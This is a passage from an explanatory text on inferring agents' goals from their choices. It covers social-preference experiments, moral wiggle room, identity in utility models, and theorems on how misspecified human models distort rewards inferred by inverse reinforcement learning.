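For the students who fitted only approximately, Andreoni and Miller estimated a more flexible function:

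U = (a × own^r + (1 − a) × other^r)^(1/r).

The share *a* measures selfishness. When *r* is close to 1, a gain to one person easily makes up for a loss to the other, and when *r* is very negative, only the smaller payoff matters. The estimates of *a* were 0.76 for the nearly selfish group, 0.65 for the group closest to equal shares and 0.58 for the group closest to maximising the total. When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23% of the tokens on average, but hardly any student gave close to that share.

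Some people would rather have less than fall further behind. In one session, 34 students also faced fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much every token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student who held 10 tokens while the other person held 130 could take $1 and let the other person have $13, or reduce both amounts. Eight of the 34 reduced the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. These choices violate the assumption that more is always better. Andreoni and Miller could still explain all the choices of four of the eight with a utility function that dropped this assumption, but not those of the other four.

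The estimated functions also predicted average giving in several earlier experiments fairly well. But Andreoni and Miller left out two prominent studies in which people gave only 9% and 15% on average. Those studies used a double-blind procedure, which prevents even the experimenters from finding out who gave what. Hiding people's identities doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so a utility function that depends only on the two payoffs can't explain why people would give less. Andreoni and Miller suggest adding features of the situation, such as the level of anonymity, to the utility function, and leave the question of how these features affect preferences to later work.

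### Inferring help and hindrance

In the token task, the observer knows how much each point is worth to the recipient. Outside the laboratory, an observer may have to infer what one agent wants in order to tell whether another is helping. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, model an agent whose reward is

w × (the reward it expects the other agent to get) − the cost of its own action.

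The agent helps if w is positive and hinders if w is negative. Suppose a large agent in a maze can push a boulder out of a small agent's way, which lowers the large agent's own utility by 2 but raises the small agent's chance of reaching a flower from 20% to 80%. The flower is worth 1 to the small agent. For a helper with w = 5, pushing the boulder is worth 5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1 more than standing still. For a hinderer with w = −5, it is worth 5 less than standing still. With β = 1, the helper pushes the boulder with probability 73% and the hinderer with probability 0.7%, so a push is about 100 times as probable from the helper as from the hinderer.

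The calculation is recursive, because the observer has to work out what the large agent expects the small one to do. In principle the small agent could also consider what the large one is planning, and so on without end. Ullman and colleagues stop early. Their small agent treats the large one's moves as random, apart from a preference for cheap moves. The observer doesn't need to know the small agent's goal, and can add up the probabilities over all the goals it might have:

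P(large agent's goal | actions) ∝ Σ P(actions | both goals) × P(both goals), with the sum running over the small agent's possible goals.

The number of reasoning levels an agent uses is also unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) describes a model that infers this number, but the model assumes that all the agents share the same known rewards.

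Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 96 short clips from 24 scenes in a maze with a flower and a tree. After each clip, people judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. The researchers compared their planning model with one that relied on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. Overall, the two models correlated similarly with human judgments, at 0.83 for the planning model and 0.77 for the cue model. But for distinguishing helping from hindering, the planning model's correlation was 0.73 and the cue model's was 0.44. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

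The planning model's judgments sometimes differed from people's early in a scene. In one case, the small agent is about to enter the room containing the flower when the large agent pushes it one step forward and then leaves for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. It was not strong evidence in the model, because the small agent was nearly there and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are hopeless, which the helper in their model would never do. As in the earlier studies with onlookers, the experiment measured only agreement with human judgments.

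The model also assumes that agents know their environment and can predict each other accurately. Otherwise, helping and hindering can look identical. Suppose the large agent wants to hinder the small one and wrongly believes that the small one is heading for the tree. The large agent therefore clears the way to the flower to lure the small one off course. The push now has the value (−5) × (−0.6) − 2 = 1, the same as for a helper. An observer who assumes that the large agent's belief is correct can therefore infer a goal with the wrong sign.

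### One kind act, several explanations

Most favours also give the agent something to hope for in return. Suppose Clara helps her neighbour Dev move house. A rough account of what helping is worth to her is

w × (benefit to Dev) + p × (value of a returned favour) − the cost she expects,

where p is the probability that Dev will return the favour. Say that the help is worth 10 to Dev, a returned favour would be worth 10 to Clara, and the move takes an afternoon, which costs her 4. At least three explanations make helping worth 1 to her:

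| Explanation | Weight on Dev (w) | Probability of a returned favour (p) | Cost she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about Dev | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| She expects repayment | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| She cares a little and underestimates the work | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

An observer could distinguish these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time. If Clara was hoping Dev would return the favor, she would lose interest on learning that Dev was about to move abroad. If she had underestimated the work, she would decline after helping someone else move and seeing how long it takes.

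Experimenters use anonymous recipients and single decisions to remove the hope of repayment, but people may still expect kindness from others like them. Chen and Li describe an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari in which people cooperated more with members of their own group when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when people moved first and believed their partner would respond. Yamagishi and Kiyonari concluded that people had favoured their own group because they expected its members to cooperate, and that they no longer needed to rely on group membership when their partner could respond to their choice.

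### Choosing not to know

An observer could rule out repayment and wrong forecasts and still misread Clara's choice of $5. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people who split money fairly care about the result. In one version, people could see both their own payoffs and the other person's. They could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 each, and most chose $5 each. In another version, they could see their own payoffs of $6 and $5 but not the other person's. Taking the $6 might leave the other person with $1 instead of $5, or it might give both people more. They could find out for free by clicking a button.

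If Clara cares about the stranger's payoff enough to split fairly, she should click. Suppose her ρ is 0.3 and the two possibilities are equally likely. If she clicks, she takes $5 when her interests conflict with the stranger's, which is worth 5 to her. When they don't conflict, she takes $6, which is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. The average is 5.35. If she takes the $6 without clicking, the average is (4.5 + 5.7)/2 = 5.1. Clicking raises her average by 2.5ρ − 0.5, which is positive when ρ is above 0.2. Anyone who would split fairly when the payoffs are visible has a ρ above 0.2, and so has a reason to click.

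According to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44% of participants in the original experiment chose without clicking to reveal the hidden payoffs. Dana and colleagues found that people were significantly less generous in this version than when the payoffs were visible. In another version, described in Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), two people decided together, and a third person lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each was then much more likely to choose selfishly, although when one person's choice did affect the outcome, it still determined whether the third person got $1 or $5. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

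The finding has held up well. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose not to know, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so it doesn't seem to depend on what participants expect the experimenter to think. Giving was also lower in the double-blind studies that Andreoni and Miller left out. Together, these results suggest that some people are generous because of an audience and others because of their self-image.

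Inattention is another possible explanation. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to find out, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. People who click through without thinking would behave like this, but so would people who want an excuse, because failing to ask is easier to excuse than asking not to know. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention may account for a sizable portion of the ignorance. They also report that people readily find out when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, which inattention alone wouldn't explain.

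### Acting as a certain kind of person

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2000) proposed adding identity to the utility function. In their model, people belong to social categories, and each category comes with prescriptions about how its members should behave. Utility depends on the agent's actions, on other people's actions and on an identity term, which is lower when the agent departs from a prescription. A simple version is

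U = value of the outcome − t × (departure from the prescription),

where t is how much the identity matters to the agent.

Suppose Clara doesn't care about the stranger's payoff but thinks of herself as a fair person, and fair people don't knowingly take more for themselves when it leaves someone else with less. Breaking this rule lowers her utility by 2. When she can see the stranger's payoffs, taking $6 is worth 4 to her, so she takes $5. When they are hidden, taking $6 without clicking is worth 6, while clicking would give her an average of (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, so she prefers not to know. The table compares her with the Clara who puts a weight of 0.3 on the stranger's payoff.

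| Situation | Clara cares about the stranger's payoff | Clara cares about being fair |
|---|---|---|
| $6 and $1, or $5 each | Takes $5 | Takes $5 |
| Stranger's payoffs hidden | Clicks to find out | Takes $6 without clicking |
| $6 and $4, or $5 each | Takes $6 | Takes $5 |

An observer who saw only choices like those in the first row could fit an altruistic utility function to either Clara, and it would keep predicting those choices perfectly. For the Clara who cares about being fair, its predictions would fail once she could avoid knowing or the stranger had less to lose.

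Akerlof and Kranton's model takes the agent's identity as given. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2011) model people who are unsure what kind of person they are. At the moment of choosing, they know how much they care, but later they remember what they did better than why they did it. They then infer their values from their actions, much as an IRL program would. Each action therefore also serves as a signal to the agent's future self:

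value of giving = v − cost + s × [P(caring | gave) − P(caring | didn't give)].

Here v is how much the agent values the recipient's gain, and s is how much the agent wants to believe they are a caring person.

Suppose a gift costs $10. A caring person values the recipient's gain at 8, an uncaring person values it at 2, and both have s = 5. If caring people give and uncaring people don't, anyone who remembers their choice can be sure which type they are, so the term in square brackets is 1. Giving is then worth 8 + 5 − 10 = 3 to a caring person and 2 + 5 − 10 = −3 to an uncaring one, so only caring people give, as assumed. An observer who considers only outcomes would conclude that the giver values the recipient's gain at 10 or more, when the true figure is 8.

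Now suppose Clara, a caring person, can cross the road before a charity collector speaks to her, and will later believe she was in a hurry. Not giving would then be no evidence of what kind of person she is, so the self-image term disappears. Giving is worth 8 − 10 = −2, so she crosses the road.

As with probability and utility, an observer can infer only a product from the choices, here s times the change in the person's confidence that they are kind. Someone with s = 5 whose self-image depends entirely on this gift gains 5 from giving. Someone with s = 50 who is already confident of being kind, and whose confidence changes by only 0.1, also gains 5. An observer could try to separate them by watching how they behave after doing something generous, because in this model a person who already feels sure of being kind gains less from another generous act.

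James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued that some decisions follow a logic of consequences, in which the agent compares what each action would lead to. Others follow a logic of appropriateness, in which the agent asks what kind of situation this is, what role they have in it, and what someone in that role does. Suppose Clara is the treasurer of a sports club and a friend asks to borrow from the club's account. She refuses because treasurers don't lend club money to friends, without considering how much interest the club might earn.

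We can always write a utility function for such an agent by giving a reward of 1 for doing whatever the role requires. This is the greedy explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann apply to any policy, and it doesn't predict what Clara would do in another role. To test for role-following, the observer could raise the interest rate, which should make no difference, and then ask Clara again after she has left the post. But an agent who weighs consequences and gives breaking the rules a very low utility would pass the same test. If Clara refuses every offer up to $1,000, the observer knows only that she either values keeping the rule at more than $1,000 or isn't weighing consequences at all.

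### What a group label changes

Chen and Li measured how group identity changes the weights that people put on each other's payoffs. Their 566 participants were mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, the researchers grouped people by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Group members then chatted online about two more paintings, and everyone divided tokens between pairs of other people. When one of the pair was from their own group and one was from the other, participants gave more to the member of their own group, by between 32% and 38% of the tokens.

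Participants then played a series of two-person games for money, without learning the results until the end. In many of these games, the second player could help or harm the first, sometimes at a cost. Chen and Li fitted the weighted-average formula to the second players' choices, using a Boltzmann model to allow for noise:

| Other player | Weight when ahead (ρ) | Weight when behind (σ) |
|---|---|---|
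| Same group | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Other group | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| No groups (separate sessions) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

People put 47% more weight on the payoff of someone earning less than them if that person was in their own group. They were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward a group member for a kind move, and 13 points less likely to punish one for an unkind move. In sessions without groups, the weight was closer to what people gave their own group, so dividing people into groups may have reduced their concern for outsiders more than it increased their concern for each other. The person deciding moved last and had an anonymous partner, so direct repayment can't explain the difference.

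These changes are large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose someone with these average weights can keep $10 and leave the other player with nothing, or choose $6 for each of them. The equal split is worth 6 to this person. Keeping the $10 is worth 5.3 if the other player is from the same group and 6.8 if not. So a shared taste in paintings, the only difference between the two cases, is enough to make this person choose the equal split instead of keeping the $10.

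However, an observer can't apply the average weights to a particular person. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) distinguishes people by how "groupy" they are, and reports that participants from the counties where manufacturing's share of employment fell most were significantly more likely to be groupy.

People also have several identities, and the one they have in mind can change. Chen and Li cite a 1999 experiment in which Asian-American women took a maths test after answering a questionnaire. They did best when the questionnaire drew attention to their being Asian and worst when it drew attention to their being women. Another study they cite found that reminding people of their ethnicity or gender moved their attitudes to risk and delay closer to the stereotype of their group. Researchers have struggled to replicate many results of this kind, so the size of these effects is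 uncertain. If the effects are real, even a preliminary questionnaire can change the rewards that an observer is trying to infer.

### Making identity part of the state

A reward function can depend on anything the observer includes in the state, so the observer can handle these cases by adding who is watching, what the agent knows, which group the other person belongs to and what the agent currently believes about itself. The reward for taking $6 is then different when Clara knows that it leaves someone with $1, and her behaviour is consistent again. Chen and Li add group membership to the state, which works well because they assigned the groups themselves and so knew who belonged to which.

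The reply is correct, but the extra variables make the reward function harder to identify. If the reward can be completely different in every context, choices in one context provide no evidence about any other, and tests of consistency become much weaker. Clara's token choices, for example, no longer contradict each other if a friend was watching in round 1 and nobody was watching in round 2. An observer who can always find such a difference between two choices can explain any behaviour.

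The observer can learn across contexts only by assuming that the context changes the reward in a limited way. Chen and Li assume that a shared group multiplies ρ by one number and σ by another, which adds only two parameters. For the identity term, the observer might assume that the penalty for breaking a rule is the same however much the other person loses. Clara's choice when the stranger would get $4 then distinguishes fairness from altruism, as in the table of her choices. But if the penalty grows in proportion to the stranger's loss, she would take the $6 in that case too, and only her refusal to click would show that she cares about being fair.

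The observer also needs to know the values of the new variables. Experimenters can control an audience or a group label, but they can't directly see what Clara believes about herself, and this belief changes with each choice she makes and remembers. In a new situation, the observer has to guess how she will describe that situation. For example, knowing the weight she gives to members of her own group does little to predict how she will treat a new colleague unless the observer knows whether she counts the colleague as a member. Researchers who fit altruism weights to language models with assigned personas face the same difficulty, because the weights may describe only the persona.

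An assistant would have to settle this before helping Clara with the hidden payoffs. Clicking the button for her would raise her average by 0.25 if she cares about the stranger's payoff, but lower it by 0.5 if she cares about being fair. Even if the assistant knew she cares about being fair, it would have to decide whether her wish not to know is one of her goals or a lapse from them. Her choices can't settle that, so the assistant would need a normative assumption.

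## What a wrong model of the agent does to the inferred goal

Every method described so far relies on a model of how the agent makes mistakes, and no model of a person will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers have measured differences between human behaviour and what the standard models generate. An observer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model will let them infer a nearly correct goal.

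Steinhardt and Evans argued in a 2017 essay that a model can predict an agent's actions well and still be wrong about its values. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time.

A model with the right goal can predict behaviour better than one with the wrong goal, but only if it also gets the details right. Suppose Hana studies verb tables on 99 evenings and sits a language exam on day 100. In one model, she enjoys verb tables, so each evening of study has a probability of 99% and the exam only 1%. In another, she wants to pass the exam, which is her real goal, but takes the odd evening off, so each evening of study has a probability of 90% and the exam 99%. Her actual behaviour is about 127 times as probable under the first model.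 The second would fit better only if it gave each evening of study a probability of more than about 94.5%.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the argument that the right model should better predict the finer details of behavior, since someone who wants to pass an exam will study in a way that helps them pass. They find this reasonable but not reassuring. Researchers once expected language models that represent the tree structure of sentences to predict text better than models that treat it as a sequence of words, but the simpler models predicted better.

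The observer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. If the observer wrongly believes that an action is available, and the agent never takes it, the observer may conclude that the agent strongly dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors do no harm. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the one that the agent really uses. If the true reward function is R\*, an observer with unlimited data ends up with a reward function R_h that satisfies

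f(R_h) = g(R\*).

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. Skalse and Abate ask whether R_h and R\* have the same optimal policies and, as a stricter test, whether they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No error is harmless | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Harmless if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β is harmless |
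| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only a wrong weight on randomness is harmless |

An observer who assumes optimality takes the agent's actions to be exactly the best ones. If the agent does anything else, the observer gets the wrong set. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality takes only the most frequent action in each state to be the best, so the exact pattern of the noise doesn't matter as long as the best action is the most frequent one. That condition fails for the walker who sets off for a locked library every Monday, and for any agent with a bias strong enough to change its most frequent choice.

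An observer with the wrong model of an agent can identify the agent's best option and still misjudge the others. Suppose a walker has three destinations, worth 10, 9 and 0, and goes to the best one 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann observer correctly identifies the best destination but concludes that the other two are equally good because the walker visits them equally often. If the best one closed, the observer would have no reason to recommend the destination worth 9 over the worthless one.

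### Small errors that reverse the goal

The Boltzmann formula also contains a discount factor and a transition rule, and the observer can get these wrong too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and those at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any that does not.

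They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference, and for any model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including all three in the table.

This can happen with the walker at the junction, for whom turning left is worth 8 and turning right 9. Suppose the observer infers both values correctly but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. One reward function that fits gives the walker 899 for entering the street and −1,000 for arriving at the library, since 899 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 9. With the true discount factor, however, these rewards make turning right worth 899 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −1, so the observer would advise the walker to turn left.

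Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the transition rule. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 for two outcomes average 0 if the outcomes are equally likely, but 20 if the probabilities are really 51% and 49%.

Both examples depend on enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the observer knew that no reward at the junction was below 0, the error in the value of turning right could be at most about 0.1, and the advice would be correct. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid their negative results, but the observer must then be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

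Another of their theorems covers agents whose behaviour is close to what the model predicts but not identical. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, even an arbitrarily small error in the policy can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 1 or more from the true one. With β = 1, a walker who prefers the library by 0.01 turns right 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the bakery by 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. Their goals are exact opposites, but an error of half a percentage point in predicting their behaviour is enough to mistake one for the other.

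### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is just as discouraging. The reward function has parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ\*. The error in the model of the agent is the KL divergence between the agent's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

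The first theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. In every such case, there is an agent whose most likely actions are the observed ones and whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible.

Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ represents which end they prefer. Someone with θ close to 0 likes low settings, but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny distance of 1. If this range is narrow enough, they will still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model is nearly perfect. But an observer using the model who sees one setting of 1 will infer that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent unlikely, because the model's error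 has to fall exactly on the actions in the data.

Their second theorem rules out quirks like this with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again, and the probability of an action has to respond to the parameters at a minimum rate, c. Under this condition, and if only one θ fits the agent's true behaviour best,

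average of (estimated θ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average on the right runs over the states that the agent visits.

The reasoning is fairly simple when there is plenty of data. The observer's estimate fits the behaviour best under the assumed model. If the true parameters are a distance d from this estimate, the condition implies that they fit worse by at least (c/2)d² per choice. But they can't fit worse by more than the KL divergence, because no model predicts the agent better than the agent's own probabilities do. So (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence. Since this bounds the squared error, reducing the divergence to a hundredth reduces the bound on the error only to a tenth.

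### Why the theorems are compatible

Hong and colleagues apply their bound to a wrong discount factor, the same mistake for which Skalse and Abate prove that no good guarantee exists. The results differ because they make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Suppose the observer of the walker knows that the street is worth 0 and has to infer only the library's reward. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.9, they infer that the library is worth 9/0.89, or about 10.1, instead of 10. The KL divergence is about 0.001 and c is about 0.15, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.12, and the actual error is 0.11.

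If the street's reward is also unknown, infinitely many combinations fit the walker's choices, including 899 and −1,000. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best-fitting parameters are unique. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, that log-concavity is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample to log-concavity, a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

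The two pairs of theorems also measure error differently. By Hong and colleagues' measure, confusing a preference of 0.01 for the library with one of 0.01 for the bakery is a tiny mistake. By Skalse and Abate's measure, it is the worst possible mistake, because a system that optimises the inferred reward function would always go to the wrong place. A nearly indifferent walker would lose little from this, but a walker with β = 0.001 who prefers the library by 10 behaves in exactly the same way and would lose a lot.

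One bad case is enough to prove that no guarantee exists. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that an observer could still infer most reward functions correctly.

Hong and colleagues' experiments fit this reading, because each had a single unknown number. In one, simulated agents in a grid could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In another, the unknown was the position of the landing pad in the game Lunar Lander. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model.

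The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. They then moved the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play towards this imitation, and the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of a model trained on the players themselves. A researcher who improves a model by hand may fix one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the inferred goal less accurate.

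### Biases built into the planning equation

To find out how much a wrong model costs in typical cases, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan created a range of biased agents for *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, which an optimal planner uses to work out the value V of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s,a) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum running over the next states s′.

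They then altered one part at a time:

| Part | Alteration | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with a Boltzmann-weighted average | Random errors |
| P | Raise each probability to a power and rescale | Thinking events are more, or less, controllable than they are |
| P | Give extra weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Take a logarithm and multiply losses by a constant | Loss aversion and insensitivity to large amounts |
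| Sum of r and γV | Replace it with a rule that favours the larger of the two | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ | Lower it, stop after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The agents acted in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states each, and the observer had to choose among 64 reward functions. The score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

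When the observer treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This mistake also mattered much more than which bias the agent had. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to the only reward close enough to notice. The observer assumes the agent has also seen a distant reward, and concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

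Part of this loss comes from overconfidence, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily and β = 10 gives each choice a lot of weight.

A rough model of the bias was often enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did an observer who mistook an agent that planned only a few steps ahead for one with a low discount factor. These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor, because the observer knew that only three states had rewards and that each reward had one of four values.

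### Why a known bias can reveal more

When the observer knew both the type and the strength of the bias, it could learn more from a biased agent than from an optimal one. Given enough data, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. At 30 steps, the observer learned the most from a moderately optimistic agent.

An optimal agent reveals only which action is best, and the same action may be best under many reward functions. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the first option, so its choices don't show which of the three values is correct. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the value, so an observer who knows β can eventually work out the value. Chan, Critch and Dragan express this as the *mutual information* between the reward function and the policy,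 which is how much learning the policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the reward function. They prove that it can be zero for an optimal agent and as high as possible for a Boltzmann-rational one.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into a lane between two others and the observer had to infer how much the driver cared about speed. There were four possible answers, so an observer with no data would have a log loss of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preference, and the log loss was 1.383. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For these drivers, the observer's log loss was 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the right answer, compared with 25% with no data.

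The observer knew the planning horizon exactly in these tests. Chan, Critch and Dragan acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. An observer who assumed a longer horizon could wrongly conclude that the same short-sighted driver doesn't mind leaving the road.

### Language models as observers

A language model that infers what a user wants also relies on implicit assumptions about how people decide. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they do.

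A wrong assumption about how an agent chooses can distort the goal inferred from its choices. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning a weekend trip and takes £45 instead. An observer who expects people to maximise expected value will conclude that the trip is worth less than £90 to them. If the person dislikes risk, the trip may be worth £150 to them.

Liu and colleagues also found that when models inferred people's preferences from their choices, the models' answers correlated strongly with those of human onlookers, who also tend to assume that others are rational. This is one more reason not to treat agreement with onlookers as proof that an inference is correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the result may not hold for current models.

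### Checks an observer can run

An observer can test a model of an agent in environments that it didn't use for the inference, preferably ones where the competing models predict different behaviour. If the language school cancels Hana's exam, the model in which she enjoys verb tables still assigns a 99% probability to her studying each evening. Suppose the other model now assigns 10%. Each evening that Hana doesn't study is then 90 times as probable under the second model, so two such evenings outweigh the factor of 127 by which the previous 99 evenings favoured the first. Another 99 evenings before an exam would only have added to the evidence for the wrong model.

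Accurate predictions in new environments don't guarantee that the inferred goal is right. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network that predicted best on new grids had inferred almost worthless rewards. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a wrong model of the agent or from ambiguity in the reward function, which can matter in a new environment even when the model is right.

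A simpler check is to compare an agent's choices in the same state at different times or after different routes. If the choices differ by more than chance would explain, the policy isn't stationary, and the agent may be learning, forgetting or getting tired. This check can't detect a stable bias, such as a permanent mistake about the opening hours.

The observer can also run the inference with several models of the agent. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1 whenever she does it, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a rational agent would do it on the first day or never. She waits until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes that she is optimal apart from noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it, this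 observer's estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it began, because under that assumption only very noisy choices can explain what she did. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

If different models of the agent lead to different inferred goals, the observer knows that the conclusion depends on an assumption about the agent. Comparing the models can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if the writer was waiting for data that arrived on the ninth day, both observers would misunderstand the delay. Weighting the models by how well they predict doesn't always help. In Hana's case, it would give more weight to the wrong model.

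Even with a single model, an observer can slightly vary the discount factor and the transition rule to see whether the advice changes. The observer who inferred rewards of 899 and −1,000 would find that the advice depends on whether the discount factor is 0.89 or 0.9. This check detects fragile conclusions, but it misses wrong conclusions that stay the same under small changes to the model.

The most direct way to test an inference method is to assign people a goal and see whether the method recovers it, as Hong and colleagues could do with the landing pad. This test can reveal errors from any source, but only for goals that an experimenter can assign. Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated agents because they saw no reliable way to find out people's own reward functions. Researchers could ask people what they want, but would then have to make assumptions about how biases affect the answers.

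## Whether a utility description reveals what an agent wants

Methods that infer goals assume that the agent has some. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner ends every night at its charger in the living room. An observer could describe it as maximising a utility function that gives 1 for ending the night at the charger and 0 for ending it anywhere else. The observer might mean only that the function *fits*, because an agent maximising it could have moved in the same way. A stronger claim is that the function *predicts* what the cleaner will do in new situations, such as after its owner moves the charger to the kitchen. An even stronger claim is that the cleaner is *trying* to reach the charger, and picks its movements because they lead there.

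A utility function that rewards reaching the charger can fit a robot cleaner's past behaviour without predicting what it will do next. If the cleaner follows the wall until it reaches a certain corner, it will go to the same corner after the charger has been moved to the kitchen. Even when the function predicts correctly, it may not describe what the cleaner is trying to achieve. If the cleaner steers towards an infrared signal from the charger, it will find the charger in the kitchen, but it would also steer towards a remote control with a stuck button and stay there until its battery ran out.

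### The case for as-if models

Economists often claim only that a utility function fits and predicts a person's choices. They treat the person as an *as-if utility maximiser*, someone whose choices match those of some utility maximiser, whatever mental process produces them. Milton Friedman defended such models in a 1953 essay with the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that they solve the equations of motion, although no player does this. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are.

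Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to things for the same reason, an approach he calls the *intentional stance*. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Physics describes a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of everything the program calculates.

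As-if descriptions are useful, but several can fit the same behaviour and predict different things. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believes cold makes food scarce. They suggest this description helps us anticipate how bears will respond to climate change. It would predict that bears stay awake in a warm winter. If bears responded to day length instead, they would hibernate as usual, and we might not be able to tell from past winters which description is right.

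### Utilities that fit any behaviour

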